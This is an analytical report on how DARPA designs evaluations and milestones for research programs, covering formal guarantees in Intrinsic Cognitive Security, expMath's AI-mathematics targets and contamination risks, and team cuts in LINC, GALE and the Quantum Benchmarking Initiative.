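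The study provides even less evidence about sickness. Only ten of the 22 participants answered an optional survey the next day, and one reported a headache. Even if those ten were typical, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate would be 39 percent. If all 22 had answered and none had felt ill, the bound would still be about 13 percent, too high to support the 10 percent limit in the invented example. Each person also experienced every level of lag, so nobody could tell which level had caused a headache.

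A model can also lose accuracy when researchers translate it into a form that a proof tool can handle. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro et al., 2026) describes an attempt to translate three small models of human thinking in this way. The paper comes from two universities with ICS teams, although the work may not be part of the program. One model reproduces the "fan effect", in which people take longer to recognise a fact about a person or place if they have learned many other facts about it. In one version of this model, the delay arises because several memories compete for a limited amount of activation.

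Ganeriwala and colleagues left activation and random memory retrieval out of the translation because they are hard to represent in the proof tool, so a proof about the translated version would establish nothing about the delay the original was built to explain. They translated the models by hand, which they call "tedious and error-prone", and did not run the automated verification. An evaluator should compare people's behavior with the translated model's, since any proof would be about that model.

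VeriPro has also worked on more complex models. GW Engineering's *Eyes on Trust* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts where a user is looking when lag distorts the eye-tracking data. Such a network may match human behavior better than a few simple rules, but proving anything about it is much harder. DARPA anticipated this tradeoff and asked for models faithful enough to make proofs useful but no more complex than necessary. The Collins team's 2026 publications include a paper on the formal analysis of cognitive models that involve chance, so at least one team is working on the randomness that Ganeriwala and colleagues left out.

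### What a count of guarantees rewards

DARPA measures success in both phases by the number of proved guarantees and validated models. In the second phase, it also measures how far working prototypes can implement the protections. The continued-funding clause refers to these measures.

Counting guarantees favours easy ones. A proof that pupil data stays on the headset adds as much to the total as a proof that a soldier will notice an alarm, even though the alarm proof needs a model of the mission and a good deal of evidence about attention, whereas the data proof needs only a model of how information moves through the device. A team can also make a guarantee easier to prove by weakening it, since a proof that at most half of users will feel sick counts as much as one that limits the share to a tenth. Or it can raise the total by splitting one result into separate guarantees about nausea,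 dizziness and headaches.

DARPA limited this to some extent by asking each team to cover all or nearly all of the five categories, so a team could not work only on data leaks. The prototypes in the second phase should also expose guarantees that are useless in practice. But a team can still choose the easiest problems within each category. The count of validated models has a different weakness, since it rises if the evaluator accepts a lower standard of fidelity.

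One remedy is to weight each guarantee by the harm it would prevent. Suppose one team proves nine guarantees about minor data leaks and another proves two about missed alarms. The first team leads by 9 to 2 on a simple count. If a panel of soldiers gives each leak a weight of 1 and each missed alarm a weight of 8, the second team leads by 16 to 9. If missed alarms get a weight of 4 instead, the first team leads by 9 to 8. The weights are matters of opinion and can decide the result, so the panel would have to set them before it knows what each team has proved.

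Someone outside the teams should probably choose some of the guarantees. If soldiers and the evaluator listed 20 protections that a headset needs, and the teams proved 12, everyone could see which eight were missing. If the teams chose the 12 themselves, nobody could tell from the count what they had avoided. The Collins team's published catalogue of attack patterns could be a starting point, though outsiders should add to it because a builder wrote it.

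The drawback is that in a new field an outsider may ask for things nobody can prove. DARPA said it wanted to give proposers "maximum flexibility", which is reasonable when nobody knows which guarantees are feasible. Because the program had two phases, the teams could have chosen their own guarantees in the first, and the evaluator could then have used what they learned to set a list for the second. By late 2026, neither DARPA nor the evaluator appears to have published how many guarantees the teams had proved, which ones, or how many models had failed the comparison with real people.

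## expMath: fixed targets for AI mathematics in a fast-moving field

DARPA let the Intrinsic Cognitive Security teams choose which guarantees to prove. In Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), a program to build AI that helps research mathematicians, it had a separate group of evaluators set the test problems. It also published numerical targets in April 2025, before choosing any teams. But AI outside the program has since improved so quickly that a team might meet the targets without contributing much.

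DARPA planned a single 36-month period and told bidders to budget from January 2026. The program covers pure mathematics and excludes software verification, but its evaluators also have to decide what a machine-checked proof is worth.

### Who builds and who evaluates

DARPA's broad agency announcement, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), describes two technical areas. Performers in the first build the AI systems, and performers in the second evaluate them every six months. DARPA pays the performers in both areas. An organisation may bid for both but can work in only one, even as a subcontractor. DARPA said it would make awards to national laboratories and similar centres only by exception, so the evaluators probably come from universities or companies, unlike Sandia, the national laboratory in PROVERS.

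Builders must hand over their complete software about a month before each evaluation, and the evaluators then run it on their own data. This arrangement is strong because builders can't adjust a system after seeing the problems. But if the software sent questions to a commercial model over the internet, the model's supplier could still update it after the handover.

DARPA chose 13 teams for the first cohort, including one led by New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*. UCLA has a three-year, $5 million project whose members include the mathematician Terence Tao, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026). HigherGov's contract record, *HR001126CE054*, dates that award to March 2026, two months after the start date DARPA used for budgeting. The University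 of Maryland and MIT share $2.6 million, according to Maryland Today's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*.

All three of these teams are builders. The program has begun to produce papers, such as *Lea* (2026), which describes an AI agent that formalises mathematics under a mathematician's control. But DARPA does not appear to have named the evaluators publicly, and no evaluation results seem to have come out by early December 2026.

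The targets are not go/no-go milestones. DARPA wrote in its FAQ for bidders, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), that it had no down-select planned. Teams propose their own milestones for each twelve-month period, and DARPA doesn't say what happens to a team that misses them.

### The missing-lemma test

Mathematicians usually prove a hard theorem by first proving lemmas, which are intermediate results. DARPA considers finding useful lemmas one of the slowest parts of research, and its proposed test measures that skill. The evaluators remove one or more lemmas from a paper. The system then has to state each missing lemma or an equivalent one, translate it into a formal language such as Lean, prove it, and explain the proof in ordinary language.

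A textbook theorem, far easier than research mathematics, shows what this involves. It states that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. Suppose there were only finitely many, *p₁* to *pₙ*, and let

*N = 4 × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ − 1*

This number also leaves remainder 3. By a lemma, every positive whole number that leaves remainder 3 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3, so *N* has one. That factor can't be on the list, because every prime on the list divides *N* + 1 and no prime divides both *N* and *N* + 1. The list was therefore incomplete.

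The evaluators delete the lemma and ask for the missing step. A good system would state the lemma and then prove it. The number is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. If they all left remainder 1, their product would too.

Suppose a system answers instead that *N* itself has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. This is true and fills the gap, but it is useful only in this proof. DARPA wants lemmas that mathematicians can reuse in other problems, so the answer probably deserves less than full marks. A proof checker would accept both this answer and the original lemma. Checking for logical equivalence wouldn't help either, because any two proved statements are logically equivalent. A person has to judge whether the answer serves the same purpose as the missing lemma, and a lenient judge could raise every team's score.

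DARPA's main target also omits the part of the test that involves explaining lemmas. It requires builders only to "correctly predict and prove" them. DARPA wants the program to produce collaborators for mathematicians, but it told bidders that the evaluations would focus on fully automated systems. Testing them this way makes the tests easier to repeat, but a tool that works well only with an expert's guidance would score badly.

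### Keeping the answers out of the training data

The test measures discovery only if the answer wasn't in the system's training data. Many textbooks contain the lemma about primes, so a language model could reproduce it from memory. DARPA requires would-be evaluators to plan for lemmas that are "not in the training set". But the six books it gives as examples of suitable material date from 1979 to 2016, and large models have probably been trained on many of the same results.

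As worded, the rule requires only that some of the lemmas in the evaluation be unseen. If 40 of 50 lemmas are familiar and a system recalls all 40, it needs only five of the ten new ones to score 90 percent. The evaluators should therefore report the score on new lemmas separately.

New papers are the obvious source of unseen lemmas. *LemmaBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that draws on mathematicians' research output and can be updated as often as needed. *First Proof* (2026) explains that another benchmark, RealMath, uses only questions posted after a model's training cutoff, the last date from which the model's developers collected web data. expMath's one-month handover would help here. If builders deliver their software in June and the evaluators use papers that first appear in July, the software can't have trained on those papers.

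A new paper can still contain an old lemma. The author may have posted a draft or given a lecture a year earlier. The lemma may also be known in another field under a different name, in which case a search for the same wording would miss it. The evaluators also have to block web searches and find out the training cutoff date of every model in a system. That date may be difficult to find out when a team builds on a company's model.

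Another approach is to keep the problems secret. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred problems. *First Proof* notes that OpenAI, which supports the benchmark financially, has access to some of the problems and solutions. The expMath evaluators have an advantage because DARPA funds them, so they don't need money from a company whose models they might test.

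Open problems offer the best protection, because no model could have read a solution that nobody had found. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. But a 90 percent target makes little sense for such problems, because some may be too hard for anyone to solve. Evaluators also can't measure how long a graduate student takes to solve them, because no one has.

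### Ninety percent of how many problems?

DARPA's first target for builders is to predict and prove the missing lemmas in 90 percent of evaluation problems. DARPA doesn't specify how many problems, and that number affects how much a pass means.

Suppose the evaluators use 50 problems, so a system needs 45 correct answers. If it solves each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing is the sum, for *k* from 45 to 50, of

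*C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ*

where *C*(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* problems it solves. The table gives the result for several true success rates, and for a test with 200 problems and a pass mark of 180.

| True success rate (percent) | Chance of passing with 50 problems (percent) | Chance of passing with 200 problems (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 85 | 22 | 2.5 |
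| 90 | 62 | 56 |
| 95 | 96 | 99.9 |

With 50 problems, a single system at 80 percent is unlikely to pass. But expMath has several teams, and if six independent systems all have a true rate of 80 percent, the chance that at least one passes is

*1 − (1 − 0.048)⁶ ≈ 0.26*

So if all six teams have a true rate of 80 percent, DARPA could still announce about a quarter of the time that a team had reached 90 percent. If the true rate is 85 percent, at least one of the six passes 77 percent of the time. The same probabilities apply to one unchanged system that takes six tests with fresh problems, and evaluations every six months for 36 months would allow about six tests.

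With 200 problems, a system whose true rate is 80 percent almost never passes by luck. A larger test helps much less when the true rate is exactly 90 percent. That system still fails nearly half the time, because its score is about as likely to fall below the mark as above it. The evaluators should therefore publish a margin of error with each score. At a score of 90 percent, the 95 percent margin is roughly 8 points either way with 50 problems and 4 points with 200.

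Related problems add little information, just as repeated drone flights down one street do. If the evaluators take four lemmas from each of 50 papers, a system that knows a paper's subject will tend to get all four right, so the 200 questions could be little more informative than 50 unrelated ones.

The evaluators' own target is to maximise "precision of estimation per unit of resource". A test with four times as many problems takes roughly four times the resources but only halves the margin of error. If precision means one divided by the margin of error, the larger test scores half as high, and the evaluators would score best with a test too small to be useful. DARPA could prevent this by also setting a minimum precision.

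Faulty problems can distort a score more than chance does. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, after an AI-assisted review. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and removed another seven. If all 19 had come with wrong answers, a flawless system would have scored 62 percent. Lean would catch many false lemmas in the expMath test, but it wouldn't catch a true lemma that differs from the one the author meant.

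### A hundred times faster than a graduate student

The second target is to reach a solution in one hundredth of the time a graduate student takes to repeat it by hand. The evaluators have to recruit people and time them, and DARPA wants subjects at or above the level of graduate students in mathematics.

The difficulty of the target depends on what the student has to do. If a student proves a lemma on paper in an hour, the system has 36 seconds. Translating the proof into Lean as well may take the student far longer, since NYU Tandon reports that experts can need from a day to multiple weeks to formalise a single page. If the student needs 80 hours in total, the system has 48 minutes. A system that takes ten minutes would be 6 times faster than the first student and 480 times faster than the second, so it would meet the target only if the student's task includes the translation into Lean.

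Somebody also has to decide how to treat problems that the system never solves. If the evaluators leave those problems out when they average its speed, a system that solves only easy problems will look fast.

DARPA sets no limit on computing costs in either target. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI system used 10,000 AI agents to solve a famous problem about the motion of fluids in 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years. A team with enough money can solve a problem faster by running more agents, without making its method more efficient. The expMath evaluators could prevent this by setting a fixed budget for each problem, like the one Burnham describes.

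### Progress outside the program

In its 2025 announcement, DARPA said that current AI efforts in mathematics were aimed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, rather than at professional research. It asked evaluators to cover three fields in particular and named a famous open problem in each: the Navier–Stokes problem in partial differential equations, the Riemann hypothesis in number theory, and whether P equals NP in computational complexity. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped solve the first two.

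OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that smooth fluid motion, as the Navier–Stokes equations describe it, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Alpöge found the proof while working with the company's model Claude.

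Benchmarks were also becoming too easy for AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as research-level mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) notes that formal proof benchmarks were quickly becoming saturated too, and offers unsolved problems as a replacement.

DARPA used Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate how slow mathematics can be, because Andrew Wiles's original proof had a gap that took more than a year to fix. In June 2026, DARPA's *expMath* page still described "a wide gap" between the best AI and pure mathematics research. In September, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that Anthropic had formalised the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean a week earlier and "hardly caused a stir".

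None of this proves that a public model would pass the missing-lemma test. FrontierMath problems require a final answer that a program can mark automatically, such as an integer, rather than a lemma. A system that solves one famous problem might also still fail on many ordinary ones. And Alpöge's proof wasn't fully automated. It took months of expert guidance, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

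The Riemann proof is weakest on explanation, the part of the test that DARPA left out of its target. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable paper, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already explained an earlier AI proof of a related result. DARPA wrote that understanding, not "mere technical correctness", drives mathematics forward. By that standard, a funded team could still add a great deal by explaining the Riemann proof.

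Outsiders had checked the proof by the day after the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

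This was an excellent independent evaluation, but it could be quick because everyone already agreed on what the theorem should say. For a claim that an AI system is safe, someone would first have to write the formal statement and persuade experts that it captured what "safe" means. Those steps could take much longer than checking the proof.

### Scoring against the best public system

A score against a fixed target reflects both general progress in AI and what the funded team has added. When outside progress is slow, the score mostly reflects the team's work. In expMath, general progress may raise the score more than the team's work does.

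Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best publicly available system scores 40 percent when the program starts, and a team that builds on it scores 50. Two years later, the public system scores 92 and the team, having switched to the new model, scores 93. The team has gained 43 points and met the target, but its own contribution has shrunk from ten points to one. The evaluators could see this if they also reported

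*contribution = team's score − best public system's score on the same problems*

In First Proof's second round, for example, the organisers insisted on testing publicly available models, according to Scientific American. A system from ETH Zurich, in which a council of chatbots vetted or improved ChatGPT's answers, came first and solved six of the ten problems, Nature reports. A UCLA system built on ChatGPT came second, ChatGPT alone came third, and a Princeton system based mainly on Google's Gemini came last. Testing ChatGPT alone on the same problems shows which university systems did better than it, but ten problems are too few to be sure that the order would hold in another round.

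The comparison becomes less informative as scores approach 100 percent. Suppose a team's system solves 47 of 50 problems and the public system solves 45. The team's system solves four that the public system misses, and the public system solves two that the team's system misses. Only those six problems distinguish them. If the two systems were equally good, the team would win at least four of the six about a third of the time (22 chances in 64). The evaluators therefore need many problems that the best public system fails, and they have to find new ones as that system improves. They should also run older systems on the new problems, so that they can tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse system.

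The baseline model needs the same computing budget as the teams' systems, and the evaluators should record exactly which version they tested. A public baseline will understate outside progress, since OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it had not released. But mathematicians can't use an unreleased model, so comparing against a public one better measures what a funded tool would add to their work.

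A more serious objection is that the comparison could push teams towards the wrong research. A university group with a few million dollars can't train a model to compete with OpenAI's. If its funding depends on beating the best public system, its safest plan is to put a thin layer of software on top of that system. A group that trains a small, open model to find 85 percent of the lemmas might learn much more about how to find them, but would still lose to the public system. DARPA emphasises open-source software in expMath, so it presumably values such work.

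Evaluators can partly address this problem by testing a team's idea separately from the model underneath it. In ANSR, Cai and colleagues replaced one part of their drone system at a time to see what each contributed. The expMath evaluators could similarly run the newest public model with and without a team's lemma-finding method. If the method still helps, outside progress has not made the team's contribution redundant.

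The 90 percent target would still be worth reporting, because a mathematician choosing a tool cares how often it works, not who deserves the credit. But DARPA needs the relative score to decide whether to keep paying for the work. If a team does no better than the public system in two consecutive evaluations, and its method adds nothing to a newer model, DARPA could probably spend the money better elsewhere. ARIA responded to the same pace of progress by cancelling a phase of its Safeguarded AI program. DARPA does not appear to have announced any change to expMath's targets.

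Rather than cancel work, DARPA could move some of the effort to explanation. The evaluators already need graduate students for the speed test. They could give one group of students a funded team's explanation of a lemma and another group the best public system's explanation, and ask both groups to use the lemma on a problem they hadn't seen.

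## How DARPA has cut teams: records from inside and outside verification

DARPA planned no down-select for HACMS or expMath, and in its answers to PROVERS bidders it didn't explain what happens to a team that misses a target. The verification programs therefore provide little evidence of how DARPA treats teams that fall short. No published account appears to describe a team losing its place in one of these programs because of a test result.

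That doesn't prove it never happened, because DARPA can decline a contract option without announcing it. Contract databases help only a little, because if a contract stops after the first phase, the team may have failed, finished its job or joined another team's contract. More is known about three programs outside formal verification: one on learned control, one on translation and one on quantum computers.

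### LINC: a planned cut with no public result

Learning Introspective Control (LINC), a program closely related to Assured Autonomy, develops machine learning that keeps a vehicle under control after damage or modification, such as a punctured tyre or a heavy antenna on the roof. DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021) invited proposals for the first of two technical areas, in which teams write software that relearns how the vehicle behaves. DARPA planned to open the second area, on helping the operator understand what has changed, about a year into the program.

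The announcement gives a ceiling for spending on the first area in each phase.

| Phase | Length (months) | Ceiling (millions of dollars) | Ceiling per month (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 10.3 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 15 | 8.4 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 15 | 5.3 | 0.35 |

The ceiling falls from $10.3 million to $8.4 million mostly because the later phase is shorter. The monthly amount hardly changes, so the ceilings don't suggest that DARPA expected to lose teams after Phase 0. The next ceiling is about 37 percent lower per month, and it follows a down-select that DARPA planned for the end of Phase 1.

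A cut from three teams to two would reduce spending by about a third, which roughly fits the lower ceiling. But DARPA didn't say in the announcement how many teams it expected to fund. It also first mentioned the down-select in the same sentence as the start of the second technical area, so the cut may have applied only to that area. In that case, the lower ceiling would mean less work for the same teams.

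At least one contract is public. Peraton Labs won $9.3 million in November 2022, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Peraton Labs to help develop artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. A copy of the award notice on HigherGov shows that the government initially put in about $3.6 million. If the program started with that award and kept to its schedule, the down-select was due around August 2025. DARPA does not appear to have announced whether the down-select took place or which teams remained.

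This is a pity, because LINC had a well-designed test. A member of the government's team ran it and could not bid for the second technical area. In Phase 0, the teams worked with a small tracked robot carrying a water tank. The testers could drain the tank by remote control to shift the load, and could also switch off sensors. They scored each system on how long it took to complete the trials and how often it failed or tipped over. Teams learned the dimensions of the course and the limits on its terrain before practice exercises, but not before the test at the end of the phase.

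LINC also had something close to a go/no-go milestone. DARPA wrote that the program would continue to Phase 1 only if the Phase 0 test succeeded. That condition applied to the whole program, and DARPA kept discretion over whether to exercise each team's next option, based on technical progress and available money.

### GALE: yearly targets and a threat to drop the worst team

In the mid-2000s, DARPA started Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE) to build software that could translate Arabic and Mandarin Chinese almost instantly. It hired three teams, led by IBM, the research institute SRI International and the contractor BBN Technologies. The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation* reports that DARPA would evaluate the teams every year for up to five years. After each evaluation, it could drop the worst team or shut down the whole program.

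The final goal was 90 to 95 percent accuracy by 2010. DARPA estimated that the best existing systems translated foreign news text with 55 percent accuracy, and set first-year targets of 75 percent for text and 65 percent for speech. DARPA's judges scored each translation by counting the edits a person had to make before it had the correct meaning. In its usual form, the calculation is

*accuracy = 1 − number of edits ÷ number of words in the corrected translation*

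so a 20-word sentence that needs five edits scores 75 percent. This is a fairly good measure because it depends on meaning and a builder can't easily argue with it. But all edits count equally. If the software leaves out the word "not", the sentence needs one edit and scores 95 percent, even though it tells the reader the opposite of the truth.

DARPA controlled the targets and the scoring but not the conditions of the test. According to The Spokesman-Review, the teams received the audio and documents in June, ran their own systems on them and sent in the results later, on the honour system. A team could have corrected its output by hand, though the newspaper doesn't suggest that any did. DARPA had tightened the arrangements by the time of BOLT, a later translation program. Under the evaluation plan by NIST, the US standards agency, the test material stayed hidden from the teams throughout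 the program. NIST chose the text messages for the main score, taking about 20,000 words per language from a pool of roughly 200,000.

The first-year results largely met the targets. DARPA announced its decision three months later, after all three teams had already started on the second year. Anthony Tether, the agency's director, and Joseph Olive, the program manager, decided that every team had made enough progress to continue. They raised the accuracy targets for the remaining years and made the scoring stricter.

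The delay matters for anyone copying this design. If officials take three months to decide in a yearly cycle, a team they drop has already worked through a quarter of the next year. Pausing every team would avoid paying for that work, but good researchers might leave during the pause.

All three teams were still taking part in the third year, according to Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*. That year is the clearest public example of what DARPA did when a team missed a target. *AGILE* (Makhoul, 2010), BBN's own final report on the year, lists results against what it calls go/no-go targets, four for each language, covering news articles, web text, broadcast news and broadcast conversations. BBN's team met all four for Arabic but only the web-text target for Chinese, though it came close on the other three.

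BBN's results were also the best of any team in both languages, so the other teams probably missed the same Chinese targets. Cutting every team that missed a target could have ended the Chinese work. Instead, BBN planned to put special effort into Chinese in the fourth year. UPI (2009) reported a $14 million award for BBN to continue its Arabic work but did not mention Chinese.

BBN concluded that Chinese was harder to translate. It had an obvious interest in that explanation, but human translators were also less accurate with Chinese, which gives it some support. DARPA may therefore have had a good reason to continue. Even so, if the leading team can miss a "go/no-go" target in three of four categories and keep its place, the target is closer to an ordinary goal.

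No published account appears to record DARPA dropping one of the three teams in the last two years either. GALE shows that outsiders can measure progress every year against numerical targets, but it doesn't provide an example of a team losing its funding for missing them.

### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative: stages without a competition

DARPA created the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) to determine whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. It counts a machine as useful if the value of its computations exceeds its cost. The initiative began in July 2024 as an expansion of a pilot program called US2QC. Joe Altepeter, its first manager, said at the launch that DARPA's "opening position is skepticism".

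Companies pass through three stages. The table uses DARPA's 2026 rules and its list of active companies from 8 October 2026.

| Stage | Planned length | What the evaluators examine | Maximum award per company | Active companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | Whether the concept is plausible | $1 million | 2 |
| B | About 12 months | The research plan, its risks and the prototypes needed | $15 million | 7 |
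| C | About 36 months | Components, prototypes and whether the design can be built and will work | $300 million | 6 |

DARPA calls its evaluators the independent verification and validation team. The Quantum Insider's *DARPA is Planning to Expand Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* describes about 200 experts from institutions including Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Air Force Research Laboratory and Johns Hopkins. DARPA pays both the companies and the outside experts who test them. Under DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a contractor working on the evaluation can't be affiliated with a participating company, its main subcontractors or its direct competitors. In the same document, DARPA tells national laboratories not to propose their own designs, and to contact the evaluation team if they want to take part.

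In Stage A, a company earns up to $150,000 for a kickoff meeting, $500,000 for a design review and $350,000 for a final report, and the listed deliverable is a report each time. Delivering these reports doesn't guarantee a place in Stage B, which the government awards at its discretion. DARPA has published no score that a company must reach. That is understandable, because one company traps atoms with lasers and another makes silicon chips, but it means that outsiders can't check a decision against a standard.

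### How many companies has QBI stopped?

In April 2025, DARPA (2025) announced that it had chosen 18 companies for Stage A and named 16 of them. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) lists 11 of those 16 as having advanced by November. The five not listed were Alice & Bob, Atlantic Quantum, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oxford Ionics and Rigetti.

Probably fewer than five of the 16 companies failed. IonQ had bought Oxford Ionics and Google had bought Atlantic Quantum, and both buyers were also in QBI. Rigetti said that it had not been "initially selected" and was still working with DARPA on Stage A. DARPA said that more companies might enter Stage B later.

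Nearly a year later, Rigetti, Alice & Bob and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were still not on DARPA's list of active companies. Their absence doesn't prove that DARPA rejected them, because DARPA removes a company from the list when it completes a stage and restores it only after signing the next contract. A long absence makes rejection more likely, but DARPA hasn't published any statement that it rejected them or why.

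None of the 11 companies that reached Stage B has publicly dropped out. In October 2026, DARPA moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ to Stage C, where they joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum from the pilot program. The other seven stayed in Stage B. The public record therefore shows at most a few apparent cuts, all at the cheapest stage.

DARPA says that QBI is not a competition and that every company could pass, or none. It may still have to choose among companies because of its budget. The Quantum Insider reports that Altepeter expected QBI to cost about a billion dollars. Funding six companies at the Stage C ceiling would cost $1.8 billion.

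DARPA is probably committing far less at the start than the possible $300 million per company. In October 2026, the defense department announced quantum initiatives worth about $350 million, including the four new Stage C companies and a conditional loan of $150 million to PsiQuantum, according to *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026). That leaves at most about $200 million for the four companies, or $50 million each on average. If the total covers everything DARPA has promised them so far, most of the $300 million still depends on later decisions.

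### What QBI keeps secret

Companies give the evaluators detailed designs that they wouldn't show a competitor. In return, DARPA restricts who can see those designs. Under the 2026 rules, the most sensitive data can't leave DARPA and the QBI team without the company's written permission. But DARPA shares the conclusions with other parts of the US government. In its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025), it promises to communicate a successful result "aggressively" to agencies that might want to buy or use a quantum computer.

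This arrangement gives the evaluators excellent access, and DARPA can act on their findings. But the public sees little more than a list of names, and the companies interpret their selection themselves. IBM (2026) announced that its selection for Stage C "validates the strength of IBM's path" to a quantum computer that can correct its own errors. Its research plan had passed two stages of expert review, but the team's main hardware tests take place in Stage C, which had just begun. Micah Stoutimore, who now runs the program, described Stage C as the point where "we begin moving from plans to proof", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*.

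DARPA has become more optimistic too. By October 2026, it thought that at least one company would more likely than not succeed by 2033. Two years of expert review could well justify this shift from scepticism, but two years of working with the companies might also have made DARPA more sympathetic to them. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

DARPA could publish more without revealing anyone's design. For each stage, it could give the number of companies that entered, passed, withdrew or failed, and the general reasons for failure. It could say, for example, that two plans relied on components nobody knew how to manufacture. With only a few companies failing at each stage, people might guess which ones it meant, so DARPA might have to combine the results of several stages.

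### Changing a milestone instead of ending a project

A manager whose team is about to miss a milestone can cut the project's budget, extend the deadline or rewrite the milestone instead of ending the project. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2020) studied these choices at ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, using the agency's internal records of projects that its managers changed or ended. Records like these are better evidence of enforcement than a list of terminated contracts, because they can include changes that outsiders never hear about.

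Suppose ten projects each have a milestone due in month 12. Six meet it, and managers end one that doesn't. In month 10, managers expect the other three to miss, so they lower the targets to something those teams can reach. A summary written in month 13 could report nine milestones met and one project ended. Against the original targets, four projects fell short, and three of those kept their funding.

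Lowering the target may have been the right decision for all three, but outsiders can't judge that without a record of what changed and why. GALE's published record includes some of this information. Its Chinese results missed the target, BBN offered a reason, and the work was due to continue.

Even complete records can't show what a cancelled project would have achieved with another year of funding. Managers also tend to cancel the projects that look weakest, so comparing cancelled projects with surviving ones is weak evidence of whether the cuts helped. An agency could learn more by choosing at random which borderline projects to continue, but that policy would be hard to explain to the teams whose projects were cancelled.

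ARPA-E's results don't show how often DARPA cuts teams, because the two agencies fund different kinds of work, even though they share a management model. The best public evidence on DARPA is still accounts of individual programs such as GALE and QBI, in which managers mostly let teams continue.

### The case for cutting teams

The simplest argument is that money spent on a failing team isn't available for a better one. In QBI, screening 18 companies in Stage A costs at most $18 million, or 6 percent of what DARPA might pay a single company in Stage C. Correctly rejecting even one company early, if it would otherwise have received the full Stage C amount, saves more than 16 times the cost of all the Stage A awards. Examining a design is still far cheaper than building it if the awards are smaller, but these figures are ceilings, so the real saving could be much smaller.

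Money moves to better work only if other funders pay attention to the evaluation's result. The investment newsletter quantumfrontier, in *We all want Quantum Benchmarks*, reports that the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent for up to $100 million of equity in Rigetti six months after DARPA left the company off the Stage B list. The Commerce Department may have had different goals or known something DARPA didn't, and a letter of intent isn't a completed purchase. But rejection by DARPA hurts a company much less if another part of government then offers it up to $100 million.

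A credible threat of being cut can also discourage exaggeration. If a team's funding depends on an outside test, an inflated claim may win it a contract but won't help it pass. GALE provides some support for this. Because DARPA had set the Chinese targets and judged the results, BBN had to explain its misses and say how it would address them. If BBN had chosen its own measure, it could have reported only that its error rate in Chinese speech recognition fell by 5 to 9 percent.

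Measurement made BBN's result hard to hide, though, and DARPA could have published the same scores without threatening to cut any team. HACMS had no scheduled cuts, and its red team still produced findings that nobody could have guessed from the publicity. A funder that wants honest claims should probably start with outside tests and public results, which cost less than losing a team.

The threat of being cut might also make people work harder. Before GALE's first evaluation, one of BBN's researchers told The Spokesman-Review that many colleagues would answer an email at three in the morning. Text translation accuracy rose from about 55 to 75 percent that year. But DARPA had also given the teams huge collections of data and enough money to bring in leading university laboratories. No team had the same resources and a guaranteed contract, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from fear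 of losing.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DARPA's QBI Cuts Through the Quantum Hype* makes a different argument for staged evaluation, that it gives companies and the government regular feedback on each approach. Feedback is useful even to a company that fails, provided the evaluators explain what was wrong. In QBI, the evaluators comment on each company's draft design before the company writes the final version.

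### The case against cutting teams

If missing a target can get a team cut, teams have good reason to choose targets they know they can reach. In Intrinsic Cognitive Security, teams choose their own guarantees and DARPA counts them, so a serious threat of cuts would make the easiest guarantees even more attractive. GALE avoided this problem because DARPA set the targets and raised them every year.

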